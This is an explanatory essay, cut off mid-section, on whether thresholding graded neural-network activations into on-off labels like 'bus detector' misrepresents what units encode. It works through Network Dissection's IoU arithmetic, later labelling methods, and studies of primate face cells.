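# Does treating graded activations as on-off detectors distort what model units represent?

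## Graded activations and what a threshold does to them

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the last list is useful, for instance as a set of scores for what a photograph shows. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in between. Interpretability researchers try to find out what they represent, and one of their oldest methods is to study each number separately. They collect the inputs that produce its highest values, look for what those inputs have in common, and name the component that computes the number after that shared feature. If the top photographs all show buses, they call the component a "bus detector".

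A model unit's output varies continuously, even when the unit is called a detector, a word that usually means something either on or off. Whoever named the unit has often looked only at its highest activations. Working out how much this matters mostly requires evidence from real networks and brains, but part of the answer is arithmetic, which needs a few definitions.

### Units and activations

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that produces a single number, called its activation, for each input. A unit can be a neuron, a weighted combination of neurons, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that learns to split a layer's activity into simpler components).

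A neuron gets its activation in two steps. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results, then passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive sums alone and sets negative ones to zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy case in which the previous layer supplies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

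ReLU(0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6) = ReLU(0.666) = 0.666

Another neuron in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is −3.018, so its activation is 0. ReLU therefore does have a threshold of sorts, since it sets every negative sum to 0 while preserving the differences between positive sums.

Image networks often use convolutional layers, where a small filter slides across the picture and produces a map of numbers, one per position. Researchers disagree about whether "neuron" should mean the filter or a single position on its map. Those who want one number per image usually average the map or take its highest value.

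The closest counterpart to a graded activation in the brain is the firing rate. Brain cells mostly communicate in spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly uniform size. Each spike either happens or doesn't, but the number of spikes per second varies by degrees. LibreTexts' *Computing Activation Output*, a chapter on computer models of the brain, treats one model unit's activation as the combined spiking rate of roughly 100 neurons that all respond to similar information. Some cells, such as bipolar cells in the retina, don't spike and instead pass on a continuously varying voltage. *Neurons as Detectors of Coherent Sets in Sensory Dynamics* (2025) compares the output of bipolar cells to a ReLU, but suggests an on-off step function for the spiking ganglion cells further along.

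The analogy between firing rate and activation fails at the low end of the scale. Many cells in the visual cortex have a raised baseline firing rate, so their rate can fall as well as rise. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkey visual neurons, therefore runs 1.2 million photographs through a computer model of each neuron and selects the images predicted to excite the cell most and those predicted to suppress it most. For cells with graded, roughly linear responses, the most exciting images alone would cover only half of the range. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative, so its activation doesn't show how far below zero the sum was pushed.

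Neuroscientists often describe a cell with a tuning curve, which gives its average response to each value of some stimulus property, such as the angle of a line. The same curve can describe an artificial unit. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) question the common practice of naming a cell after the stimulus at the peak of its curve. The slope is zero at the peak, so a slightly different stimulus produces almost the same response. They took a typical bell-shaped curve and calculated how much information a response carries, on average, about each stimulus. With little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, near the steepest parts of the curve. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was the one at the peak.

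So naming a cell after the stimulus that produces its peak response suits a noisy cell better than a quiet one. Units in an artificial network can count as noisy even though the network normally returns the same number for the same image, because Butts and Goldman's definition of noise includes any variation that comes from parts of the stimulus outside the property under study. Photographs contain a lot of this variation.

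A graded response varies by degrees, both within a category and between categories, whereas a categorical response stays nearly constant within a category and jumps at its boundary. The term "bus detector" describes a categorical response to buses.

### Cutting the scale

Binarisation replaces each activation with 1 if it lies above a threshold and with 0 otherwise. Researchers often set the threshold at a quantile, so that a fixed fraction of the unit's activations lie above it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) uses the top 0.5%. Other work has no explicit threshold but keeps a fixed number of top images, which has much the same effect. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranks 50,000 images by a neuron's average activation and shows only the top 20 to a vision-language model for judgement.

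An example with two invented units and ten images shows what a threshold does to graded activations. The threshold keeps the top 20%, because ten images are too few for a finer cut.

| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Either unit after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| City bus | 9.1 | 8.9 | 1 |
| School bus | 8.7 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Tram | 8.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Lorry | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Delivery van | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
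| Family car | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Garden shed | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Beach | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Before the threshold is applied, unit B has a categorical response to buses, while unit A has a graded response to something like large boxy vehicles and a weak response to sheds. Afterwards their outputs are identical, and both units would be labelled "bus detector". Unit A's response to the tram was only half a point below its response to the school bus, but it now counts the same as its response to the beach. No later labelling or statistical analysis of the last column can recover the difference between the two units.

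A quantile threshold also marks the top 20% (or the top 0.5%) of a unit's values as "on" whether or not a gap separates them from the rest. It does this for any unit whose values vary, including one that produces pure noise.

### The cost in bits

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave a way to measure how much a variable can convey. He called the measure entropy, and for a variable with two outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, it is

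H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

in bits. A split at the median makes both outcomes equally likely, so p = 0.5 and

H(0.5) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit,

which is the maximum for two outcomes. A unit that is "on" for 0.5% of inputs has p = 0.005:

H(0.005) = 0.005 × 7.644 + 0.995 × 0.00723 ≈ 0.0382 + 0.0072 ≈ 0.045 bits.

These are upper limits, because information is a reduction in uncertainty, and the information shared by the on-off value and the input can't exceed the uncertainty in the on-off value. If B is the binarised activation and X is any property of the input, the shared information is H(B) − H(B|X), which is never more than H(B).

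The amount of information in a truly continuous activation depends on how finely one can read it, so there is no single pre-threshold figure to compare with 0.045. The ten images do allow a comparison. If each is equally likely, unit A's raw column has an entropy of 3.12 bits, nearly the 3.32 needed to identify one image in ten. Thresholding reduces this to 0.72 bits. No later processing can recover the rest, because Shannon proved that a step of this kind never raises the entropy of its input.

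The same calculation for unit B gives 2.52 bits for the raw column, of which the threshold removes 1.80. Almost all of that loss is the jitter between 0.0 and 0.3, which may well mean nothing. Entropy counts distinctions whether or not they matter. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages on his opening page as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warns against confusing information with meaning.

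An entropy of 0.045 bits is therefore not, by itself, evidence against a label. Suppose buses appear in 0.5% of images and a unit is on for exactly those. Then the uncertainty about whether an image contains a bus is also 0.045 bits, and knowing whether the unit is on removes all of it. The low entropy does mean that we can learn little from a binarised unit of this kind about the wide range of images on which it is off.

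Statisticians have argued for decades about applying thresholds to measurements of people. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that a label such as "hypertensive" helps a doctor in the clinic, but object to dichotomising in research. Morera, Dane’el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, scored 612 people from 0 to 9 on health literacy and tested how accurately they read food labels. The full scores explained 8.8% of the variation in accuracy, but splitting them into "low" (6 or less) and "high" (7 or more) reduced this to 2.0%. With only two groups, the split also hid that accuracy rose with health literacy at low scores, levelled off at 6 and 7, and fell at 8 and 9.

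Morera and colleagues also cite an older result that a correlation shrinks more the further the cut lies from the mean. If the variable is normally distributed and its relationship to the outcome is linear, the correlation after the cut is the original multiplied by φ(z)/√(p(1 − p)), where z is the position of the cut in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the normal curve there, and p is the proportion of cases above the cut. A median split keeps about 80% of the correlation. A cut at the top 0.5% keeps about 20%, and therefore only 4% of the explained variance. Few units have normally distributed activations, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. If the quantity of interest jumps at the cut, as buses do for unit B, the relationship is not linear and the cut may not weaken the correlation.

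At least one published paper defends thresholding a graded scale. In *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020) studied a 0-to-10 scale for how well patients with bipolar disorder respond to lithium, using scores that 59 raters gave to 12 written cases. Once they assumed enough noise in the ratings, a split into responders (7 and above) and non-responders preserved more information about the true category than the full scale preserved about the true score. This doesn't contradict Shannon's rule, because they modelled the noise separately for the two versions of the scale, and thresholding a fixed set of readings still can't add information. But where a scale is reliable only at one end, the fine differences elsewhere may not be worth keeping. We would have to examine a network unit's lower activations to know whether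 this applies to them.

### Three questions inside the word "detector"

Calling a unit a detector implies claims about how its activations are distributed, which inputs cause them, and how later layers use them. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

If a unit worked like a switch, its activations should form two clusters with a gap between them. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) plots the activations of 15 randomly chosen units from GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and finds that each distribution has a single peak, with no second peak in the tail. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) shows one unit of AlexNet, an older classifier, in more detail. Of its roughly 718,000 activations, 596,734 are exactly zero because ReLU sets negative values to zero. The remaining 17% range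 up to a maximum of 95. If this unit has a natural boundary, it is at zero, and a threshold at the top 0.5% would count about 97% of the non-zero activations as off.

Sixteen units are a small sample, and a histogram can also make an on-off unit look graded. If only one image in a thousand shows a bus, even a unit that turned on for every bus and nothing else would add a second cluster too small to notice.

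The distribution of activations doesn't show which inputs cause them. Shuffling unit A's ten values among the ten images would leave its histogram unchanged but make its tuning nonsense. Oikarinen and colleagues call a description of which inputs activate a unit an input-based explanation, and they say its goal is to approximate, in words, the function from input to activation. That function covers the tram and the shed as well as the buses. A label taken from the top images approximates only part of the function and doesn't reliably describe the rest.

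The next layer multiplies a unit's activation by a weight. With a weight of 0.5, unit A contributes 4.35 to a neuron in the next layer when the image shows a school bus, 4.10 when it shows a tram, and nothing when it shows a beach. This calculation doesn't use the researcher's threshold. The threshold could still summarize unit A's effect well, because the receiving neuron has its own ReLU, and other inputs may keep its sum so far below zero that only a very strong contribution from unit A can activate it. We can't tell whether this happens from unit A's activations alone.

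Neuroscience has the same difficulty. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, argue that brain activity must do more than correlate with a thing to represent it, because any brain process correlates with many things it doesn't represent. Among other conditions, the activity must also have a causal effect on behaviour. For example, many animals flee from a dark shape that grows in their field of view. The brain activity behind the flight correlates with a pattern of light, but it is usually taken to represent danger because the animal flees. Similarly, an artificial unit's activation could correlate perfectly with the presence of buses while its outgoing weights were close to zero, so removing the unit would change almost nothing in the network's output.

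## How a quantile threshold gives a unit its label

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known method for naming a unit from its highest activations. Other researchers have since refined the method, made it faster and applied the idea to language models, but most have kept its central step of looking only at the top of the unit's activation range.

### From annotated photographs to a name

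Bau and colleagues first built a probe dataset, Broden, from five existing collections of annotated photographs. Its labels cover 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset records which pixels belong to a bus. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

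For each unit in a convolutional layer, the procedure then has six steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and store the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the numbers from all positions in all images, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. Each unit gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotations. The map is coarser than the photograph, so bilinear interpolation (a weighted average of the nearest positions) fills in the values between.
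4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold as "on" and every other pixel as "off".
5. Compare the "on" pixels with the annotated pixels of each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both sets, added up over the images, divided by the number in at least one of them.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

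After step 4, the method no longer uses the size of an activation. When a unit exceeds 0.04 for several concepts, Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-ranked one.

They also asked crowd workers whether the labels fitted. The workers saw 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages leave out the units that people couldn't interpret, about a quarter of the last layer. The workers saw only the top regions, so their approval doesn't show what else a unit responds to.

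### What a score of 0.04 requires

The IoU combines two quantities that matter separately. Precision, P, is the share of "on" pixels that lie on the concept. The hit rate, H, is the share of the concept's pixels that are "on". The relationship is

IoU = 1 / (1/P + 1/H − 1)

so a unit passes the 0.04 cut-off whenever 1/P + 1/H is less than 26. If all of a unit's "on" pixels lay on buses, for example, it could pass while covering barely 4% of the bus area in the dataset.

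The sizes of the two sets determine the ratio of P to H. Suppose that 0.5% of pixels are "on" and that buses cover 1% of pixels. P is then twice H, because buses cover twice as many pixels as are "on", and the unit passes once H exceeds 5.8% and P exceeds 11.5%. A unit can therefore be labeled "bus" when 88% of its "on" pixels lie outside buses and it is "off" for 94% of bus pixels.

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels can never become a unit's label, however well the unit tracks it. Only 0.5% of pixels are "on", so even if they all lie on the concept, the IoU can't exceed 0.5% divided by the share of pixels that the concept covers. For a concept covering 12.5% of pixels, this maximum is exactly 0.04, the cutoff for a label.

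These figures need adjusting because they assume that 0.5% of the scored pixels are "on". Bau and colleagues set the threshold over the whole of Broden, but they compute the IoU for a concept only over images that have at least one label from the same category. For colours, that includes every image, so the figures hold apart from small changes due to the enlargement in step 3. For objects, it excludes some images, including those in the texture collection, and a unit may be "on" more or less often in the rest. The table shows how much this matters for a concept that covers 1% of the scored pixels.

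| Scored pixels that are "on" | Precision needed | Hit rate needed | Largest concept that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42.3% | 4.2% | 2.5% of pixels |
| 0.5% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 12.5% of pixels |
| 2% | 5.8% | 11.5% | 50% of pixels |

So the same cut-off of 0.04 requires fairly high precision from a unit that is mostly "on" outside the scored images, but very little from a unit that is often "on" within them. The restriction also leaves some errors uncounted. Even if half of a unit's "on" pixels fall on texture samples, those pixels don't lower its score for "bus".

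Many units score well above the minimum. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* singles out units for buses and aeroplanes with an IoU above 0.25 as especially good detectors. A unit with equal precision and hit rate would need 40% on each to reach 0.25. But most units score much lower. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in ResNet, the network with the most labelled units, only a small fraction of units exceed 0.04.

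A unit can have a low IoU and still be labelled correctly. For example, a unit that turned "on" at one wheel of every bus, and nowhere else, would cover only a tiny share of the bus pixels but would detect every image containing a bus. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a somewhat similar real unit, which had an IoU of only 0.09 for aeroplanes. A simple cut-off on the unit's highest activation in each picture separated aeroplane pictures from others with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

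### A measure for comparing networks

Bau and colleagues labelled units to measure how "disentangled" a network's representation is, meaning how far its separate units line up with separate human concepts. Their main statistic is therefore the number of different concepts matched by at least one unit in a layer. They report that changing the IoU cut-off changes these counts but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

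La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) note in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the method was originally meant to quantify interpretability, but researchers went on to use it extensively to describe what units recognise. A lenient cut-off does little harm to the original use, since it is equally lenient to every network, but a name for a particular unit has to be right about that unit.

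The measure did settle whether single units are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. Some researchers had earlier found that the mixtures looked just as meaningful, which would make naming a single unit arbitrary. To test this, Bau and colleagues treated the joint output of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer as a point in a space with one axis per unit. They then rotated the space at random, which turned each axis into a weighted mixture of all the original units.

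A rotation loses no information. If f(x) is the layer's output, g is the rest of the network and Q is the rotation, then

g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x))

because Qᵀ undoes Q. The rotated network can therefore classify images exactly as well as before. But the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, and partial rotations produced smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* repeats the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost labels. It also describes retraining the upper layers on top of a rotated representation. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7%, almost the same as the 51.9% that retraining achieved without the rotation.

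The rotated mixtures were also cut at their top 0.5%, but they matched far fewer concepts than the original units did. This is good evidence that the labels aren't just a by-product of the cut, which would turn even a noise unit "on" for 0.5% of positions.

But the test doesn't show that the labelled units are on-off detectors, because mixing either the graded unit A or the categorical unit B from the earlier example with 255 other units would blur its peak and probably remove its label.

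### The case for the threshold

Network Dissection uses a simple thresholding method that needs no extra training and only one pass of the images through the network. Unlike human labelling, it scales to every convolutional unit in a large model.

A quantile also adjusts the threshold to each unit's range. One unit's activations may run up to 95 and another's only to 2, so a fixed cut-off suited to the first would leave the second permanently "off". With a quantile, both are "on" equally often across the dataset, which makes their scores comparable within a network and between networks. The annotations are also yes-or-no, since a pixel either belongs to a bus or doesn't, so a thresholded map is natural to compare with them.

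One argument for a tight threshold is that it brings out what is specific to a unit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* varies the threshold from the top 0.25% of activations to the top 4%. With looser thresholds, more units get general labels such as colours and textures. One unit's best label is "painting" at the tight threshold and another's is "horse", but both become "brown" when the threshold is loose enough. On this view, the useful information is in the top 0.5% of activations.

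This shift is partly arithmetic. The largest concept that can pass covers 25 times the "on" share, which is 12.5% of pixels for a cut at the top 0.5% and 100% for a cut at the top 4%. Each pixel in Broden has one of eleven colours, so a colour covers 9.1% of pixels on average, and the most common may well be too large to pass at the tighter cut. Still, the result for brown suggests that the "horse" unit responds weakly to many brown things and strongly to horses. If so, "horse" describes the top of the unit's range and "brown" describes more of the rest, and neither word fully describes the unit.

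### Later methods and what people use now

In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced the human annotations with the output of a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically. They also changed the cutoff to the top 1% and computed the IoU over all the test images. The simple arithmetic then applies without adjustment. To pass, a concept covering 1% of pixels needs a precision and a hit rate of 7.7% each, and a concept covering more than 25% cannot pass.

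Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the top 0.5% but allowed the label to be a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their program starts from the best single concepts, tries adding one more to each, keeps the ten best results and repeats. One unit in a scene classifier had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, which was enough to pass the usual cut-off. A ten-concept formula raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the unit responded to sports grounds other than football fields. Across the layer's 512 units, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

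Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A longer formula can express this, but it still describes only the top 0.5% of activations. For a second network, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, Mu and Andreas instead counted every activation above zero as "on", which is the same cutoff used in ReLU.

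*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, which drops the fixed list of concepts. MILAN represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, highlights the regions where its activation exceeds its 99th percentile, and uses a captioning model to describe what those regions share. The captioning model was trained on about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for such sets of images. The paper concedes that these regions don't completely characterise what a unit does in the network, but argues that earlier work has put them to practical use.

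*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without annotations. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to rate how well each of 20,000 common words fits each image, then chooses the word that best fits the images on which the unit is most active. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took under 4 minutes, compared with more than 4 hours for Network Dissection and more than 14 hours for Compositional Explanations on the same hardware.

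CLIP-Dissect also provides the best experimental argument for concentrating on the top activations. Oikarinen and Weng tested several ways of matching a unit to a word on a network's final layer, where each unit stands for a known class. Cosine similarity across all images found the right class for only 10% of units on average. A method that used only the top 28 images reached 61%. The method they adopted gives the top 100 images weights that fall from 0.998 to 0.97 and every other image a weight of zero. It reached 77%, and 95% with the most suitable images.

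However, cosine similarity is only one way to use the whole activation range, and final-layer units are well suited to a threshold because training pushes each one to be high for one class and low for all the others. Units in the middle of a network have no such target. Oikarinen and Weng say that some neurons may perform different functions at different activation ranges, and that methods like theirs mostly can't capture this.

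The same approach works with text in language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. According to OpenAI's summary, the explanations covered all 307,200 neurons, and for just over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, the explanation scored at least 0.8, meaning it accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

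The explaining model sometimes receives more than an on-off value. In the method described by the research group EleutherAI, the prompt lists each token (a word or piece of a word) next to its activation, so the chosen excerpts keep some of the grading. EleutherAI's cheaper version cut the estimated cost of labelling 1.5 million features from about $200,000 to $1,300, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies automated labelling to millions of features.

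Labels from top-activating text are now routine. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls them a prominent approach for sparse autoencoder features. It trains a model on such labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues these features, but keeps only labels that pass a quality filter because their reliability varies so much. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) bases each label on a feature's top 16 contexts. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) summarises a feature by just the five distinct tokens with the highest activations, and calls this the standard way to inspect a feature without a second language model.

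For image models, the original methods are now used mostly as baselines. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) treats Network Dissection as an early method but tests against CLIP-Dissect on several current architectures. Ji and colleagues still work from the 20 images that activate a unit most, but they first check that the unit's 99th-percentile activation is well above its median. This screens out units whose top activations are not much higher than their typical ones.

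Researchers are still developing Compositional Explanations. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses how to find the best possible formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let users choose their own concepts and describe several ranges of activation separately.

### The argument in five premises

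All these methods start from a unit's highest activations. Getting from there to the claim that the unit is, say, a bus detector takes five premises:

1. Above-threshold cases mostly show the concept.
2. The concept's cases mostly exceed the threshold.
3. What lies below the threshold matters little.
4. The probe dataset covers what the unit might respond to.
5. The unit by itself is what the network reads.

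Some uses of a label don't depend on all five. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, treats its feature labels as brief anchors for the reader, not as definitive names. This use requires only that the strongest examples have something in common. A reader who concludes from the label "bus detector" that the network has or hasn't detected a bus is assuming much more.

Passing the IoU threshold of 0.04 is only weak evidence that "on" cases show the concept, or that the concept's cases turn the unit "on". If we count by pixels, a cut at the top 0.5% leaves most of the concept "off" whenever the concept covers more than 1% of the scored pixels, as many concepts do. Counting by images gives a more favourable result, as the aeroplane unit shows.

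La Rosa and Gilpin compared the activations of 512 units in a scene classifier with human annotations, pixel by pixel, using formulas of up to three concepts. In the highest of five activation ranges, which isn't identical to the top 0.5%, precision averaged 18% and the hit rate averaged 14%.

The methods exclude lower activations before labelling starts, so they provide almost no evidence that those activations matter little. The results for brown and for final-layer units come closest to testing this, and they support different conclusions.

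A unit can only get a name that the probe dataset or the word list makes available. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* acknowledges that the method will miss units for concepts absent from Broden, such as the corner of a room. A unit can also get a misleading name. Mu and Andreas found a unit whose best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A researcher who saw only the word "autobus" would have drawn the wrong conclusion about that unit.

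Bau and colleagues expected from the start that some concepts would be spread over several units, but their method scores units only one at a time. Their 2020 paper comes closer to testing how the network uses units. They removed units from a scene classifier by setting their activations to zero. Removing the four most important units for ski resorts, which had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%.

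So the network does depend on a fairly small group of these units. But setting a unit to zero removes its weak activations along with its strong ones, so the drop in accuracy could come from losing either an on-off signal for snow or a graded one.

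## Graded and categorical tuning in single neurons

Neuroscientists named cells after the stimuli that excited them long before anyone did the same with units in artificial networks. The most studied example is the face cell, which fires more to faces than to other objects. Face cells sit in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in monkeys and other primates.

Suppose one such cell fires at an average of 30 spikes per second for faces. It fires at 20 for a clock, 14 for an apple, 4 for a shoe and 2 for a chair, so its average for objects is 10. A second cell also averages 30 for faces but fires at 10 for each of the four objects. Both cells are selective for faces because they fire more for faces than for objects on average, but only the second could be categorical. The first fires more for the clock than for the shoe, neither of which is a face, so it must be responding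 to something the clock has more of, perhaps roundness.

The usual measures of selectivity can't tell these cells apart. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, use a face selectivity index,

FSI = (r_f − r_n) / (r_f + r_n)

where r_f is the average response to faces and r_n the average response to other objects, both after subtracting the cell's background rate. Each of the imagined cells scores (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5. Bardon and colleagues call a cell a face neuron if it scores above 0.5, so it only has to respond a little over three times as strongly to faces as to other things.

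Counts of selective cells have the same limitation. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron* reports that 51 of 52 visually responsive neurons in one person's association cortex and 110 of 127 in another's were face-selective. A stricter significance threshold lowered these counts to 45 and 99. These counts make it very likely that the cells prefer faces, but they don't show how the cells respond to clocks and shoes.

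### What face cells do with other objects

In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023), Vinken and colleagues found that a cell's preference for faces can be predicted from its graded responses to objects that aren't faces. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues built on this result in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), which studied responses to illusory faces, such as those people see in a slice of toast. They recorded from 371 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of eight monkeys while showing them 100 objects with an illusory face and 100 matching objects without one.

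The prediction starts with an image-classification network, which turns every picture into a list of features. For each recording site, a linear fit finds the weighting of those features that best reproduces the site's responses to pictures containing no real or illusory faces. The same weighting then predicts the site's responses to illusory faces. Predicted and observed preferences for illusory faces correlated at 0.71 in the central inferotemporal cortex and 0.76 further forward.

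If a face cell were categorical, its responses to non-faces would be flat apart from noise, and a weighting fitted to them couldn't predict which other pictures would excite it. Since the weighting does predict this, a face cell's weaker responses carry information about what drives the cell, including what drives it hardest. This is a problem for the premise that responses below a threshold matter little.

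These results call for caution for three reasons. The network's training photographs included some faces, so faces may have shaped its features. Each recording site also picks up several neighbouring neurons, and if their preferences differ, their combined response can look more graded than that of any one neuron. Finally, the shared tuning may describe only the start of a response, since *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* finds that face cells switch to a separate code for faces about 100 milliseconds after the image appears.

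Sharma and colleagues also tested which part of an illusory face excites the cells. They cut pictures into quarters and shuffled them, which destroys the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. People's ratings of how easily they could see a face fell from 7.2 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The cells' preference, measured as d′ (the gap between two average responses in units of standard deviation), fell less. After shuffling, the face-selective sites kept 37% of their original d′ in the central region and 57% further forward, compared with 15% for the human ratings.

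Most of the preference came from the "eyes". When the team showed the quarters one at a time, the summed responses to those that had contained "eyes" gave 75% of the original d′ in the central region and 78% further forward. A person shown one of these quarters alone sees a hole or a knob and rates it as such.

For real faces, though, the arrangement of features matters to some extent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge earlier experiments in which face cells responded less to a face that was upside down or cut into many small pieces. Context can matter too. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* describes face cells in two macaques that responded to the part of a scene where a face should be, given the position of a body, even when something else was there. Neither a list of local features nor the label "face" therefore fully describes these cells.

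Human recordings show the intermediate responses that graded tuning would predict. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports that the vast majority of electrode contacts that distinguished face-like objects from ordinary ones also responded selectively to human faces, and that these contacts responded much more weakly to the face-like objects than to the faces.

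### Images that beat a face

Someone could still call the cell a face detector, arguing that only faces produce its strongest responses. Clocks and round fruit excite face cells moderately, and a high enough threshold would exclude them. Bardon and colleagues tested this argument by searching for non-faces that excite the cells as much as faces do.

They used an algorithm called XDream, which links a living neuron to an image generator. The generator produces a batch of pictures, the monkey looks at them, and the algorithm uses the neuron's responses to choose the next batch. This repeats until the pictures excite the neuron strongly. The search doesn't require a theory of what the neuron prefers and isn't limited to pictures of real things.

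One cell fired at 26 spikes per second above background for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and slightly below background for other objects. For the images evolved for it, it fired at 64 spikes per second above background. When people described one of these images in a single word, the most common answers were "face" (19%) and "monkey" (16%), followed by "painting" and "art". Across all the face neurons, evolved images were about as effective as photographs of faces.

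Bardon and colleagues then asked people about 39 images evolved for face neurons, along with several kinds of comparison picture:

| Picture | Answered "yes, there is a face" | Average "faceness", from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
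| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The redrawn faces are the important control. The generator can't produce a realistic photograph, and its crude style lowers the ratings, but people still recognised most of the faces it was used to redraw. They recognised few faces in the images selected by the neurons' responses. The main weakness is that the neurons belonged to monkeys and the raters were human, so a monkey might see a face where we don't.

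In Bardon's study, the face neurons tracked faceness fairly well across 131 natural images, with an average correlation of 0.44 between their firing rates and people's ratings. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found that ratings explained about 0% of the variation between illusory faces in the central region and 2% further forward. But Bardon's pictures ranged from chairs to portraits, while Sharma's were all objects with an illusory face. Both results make sense if the cells respond to features that usually come with faces. Those features would track faceness across a wide range of photographs but much less closely within a narrow one.

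In an experiment, most of the photographs that push a face cell's response above the threshold can show faces, even if most of the images that would do so in general don't.

### Neurons with something to say no to

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied macaque neurons without selecting them for a preferred object, such as faces. The neurons were in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and V4, an intermediate stage. The team trained networks to predict each neuron's responses and kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons that the networks predicted well. They then used the networks to estimate how these neurons would respond to 1.2 million photographs.

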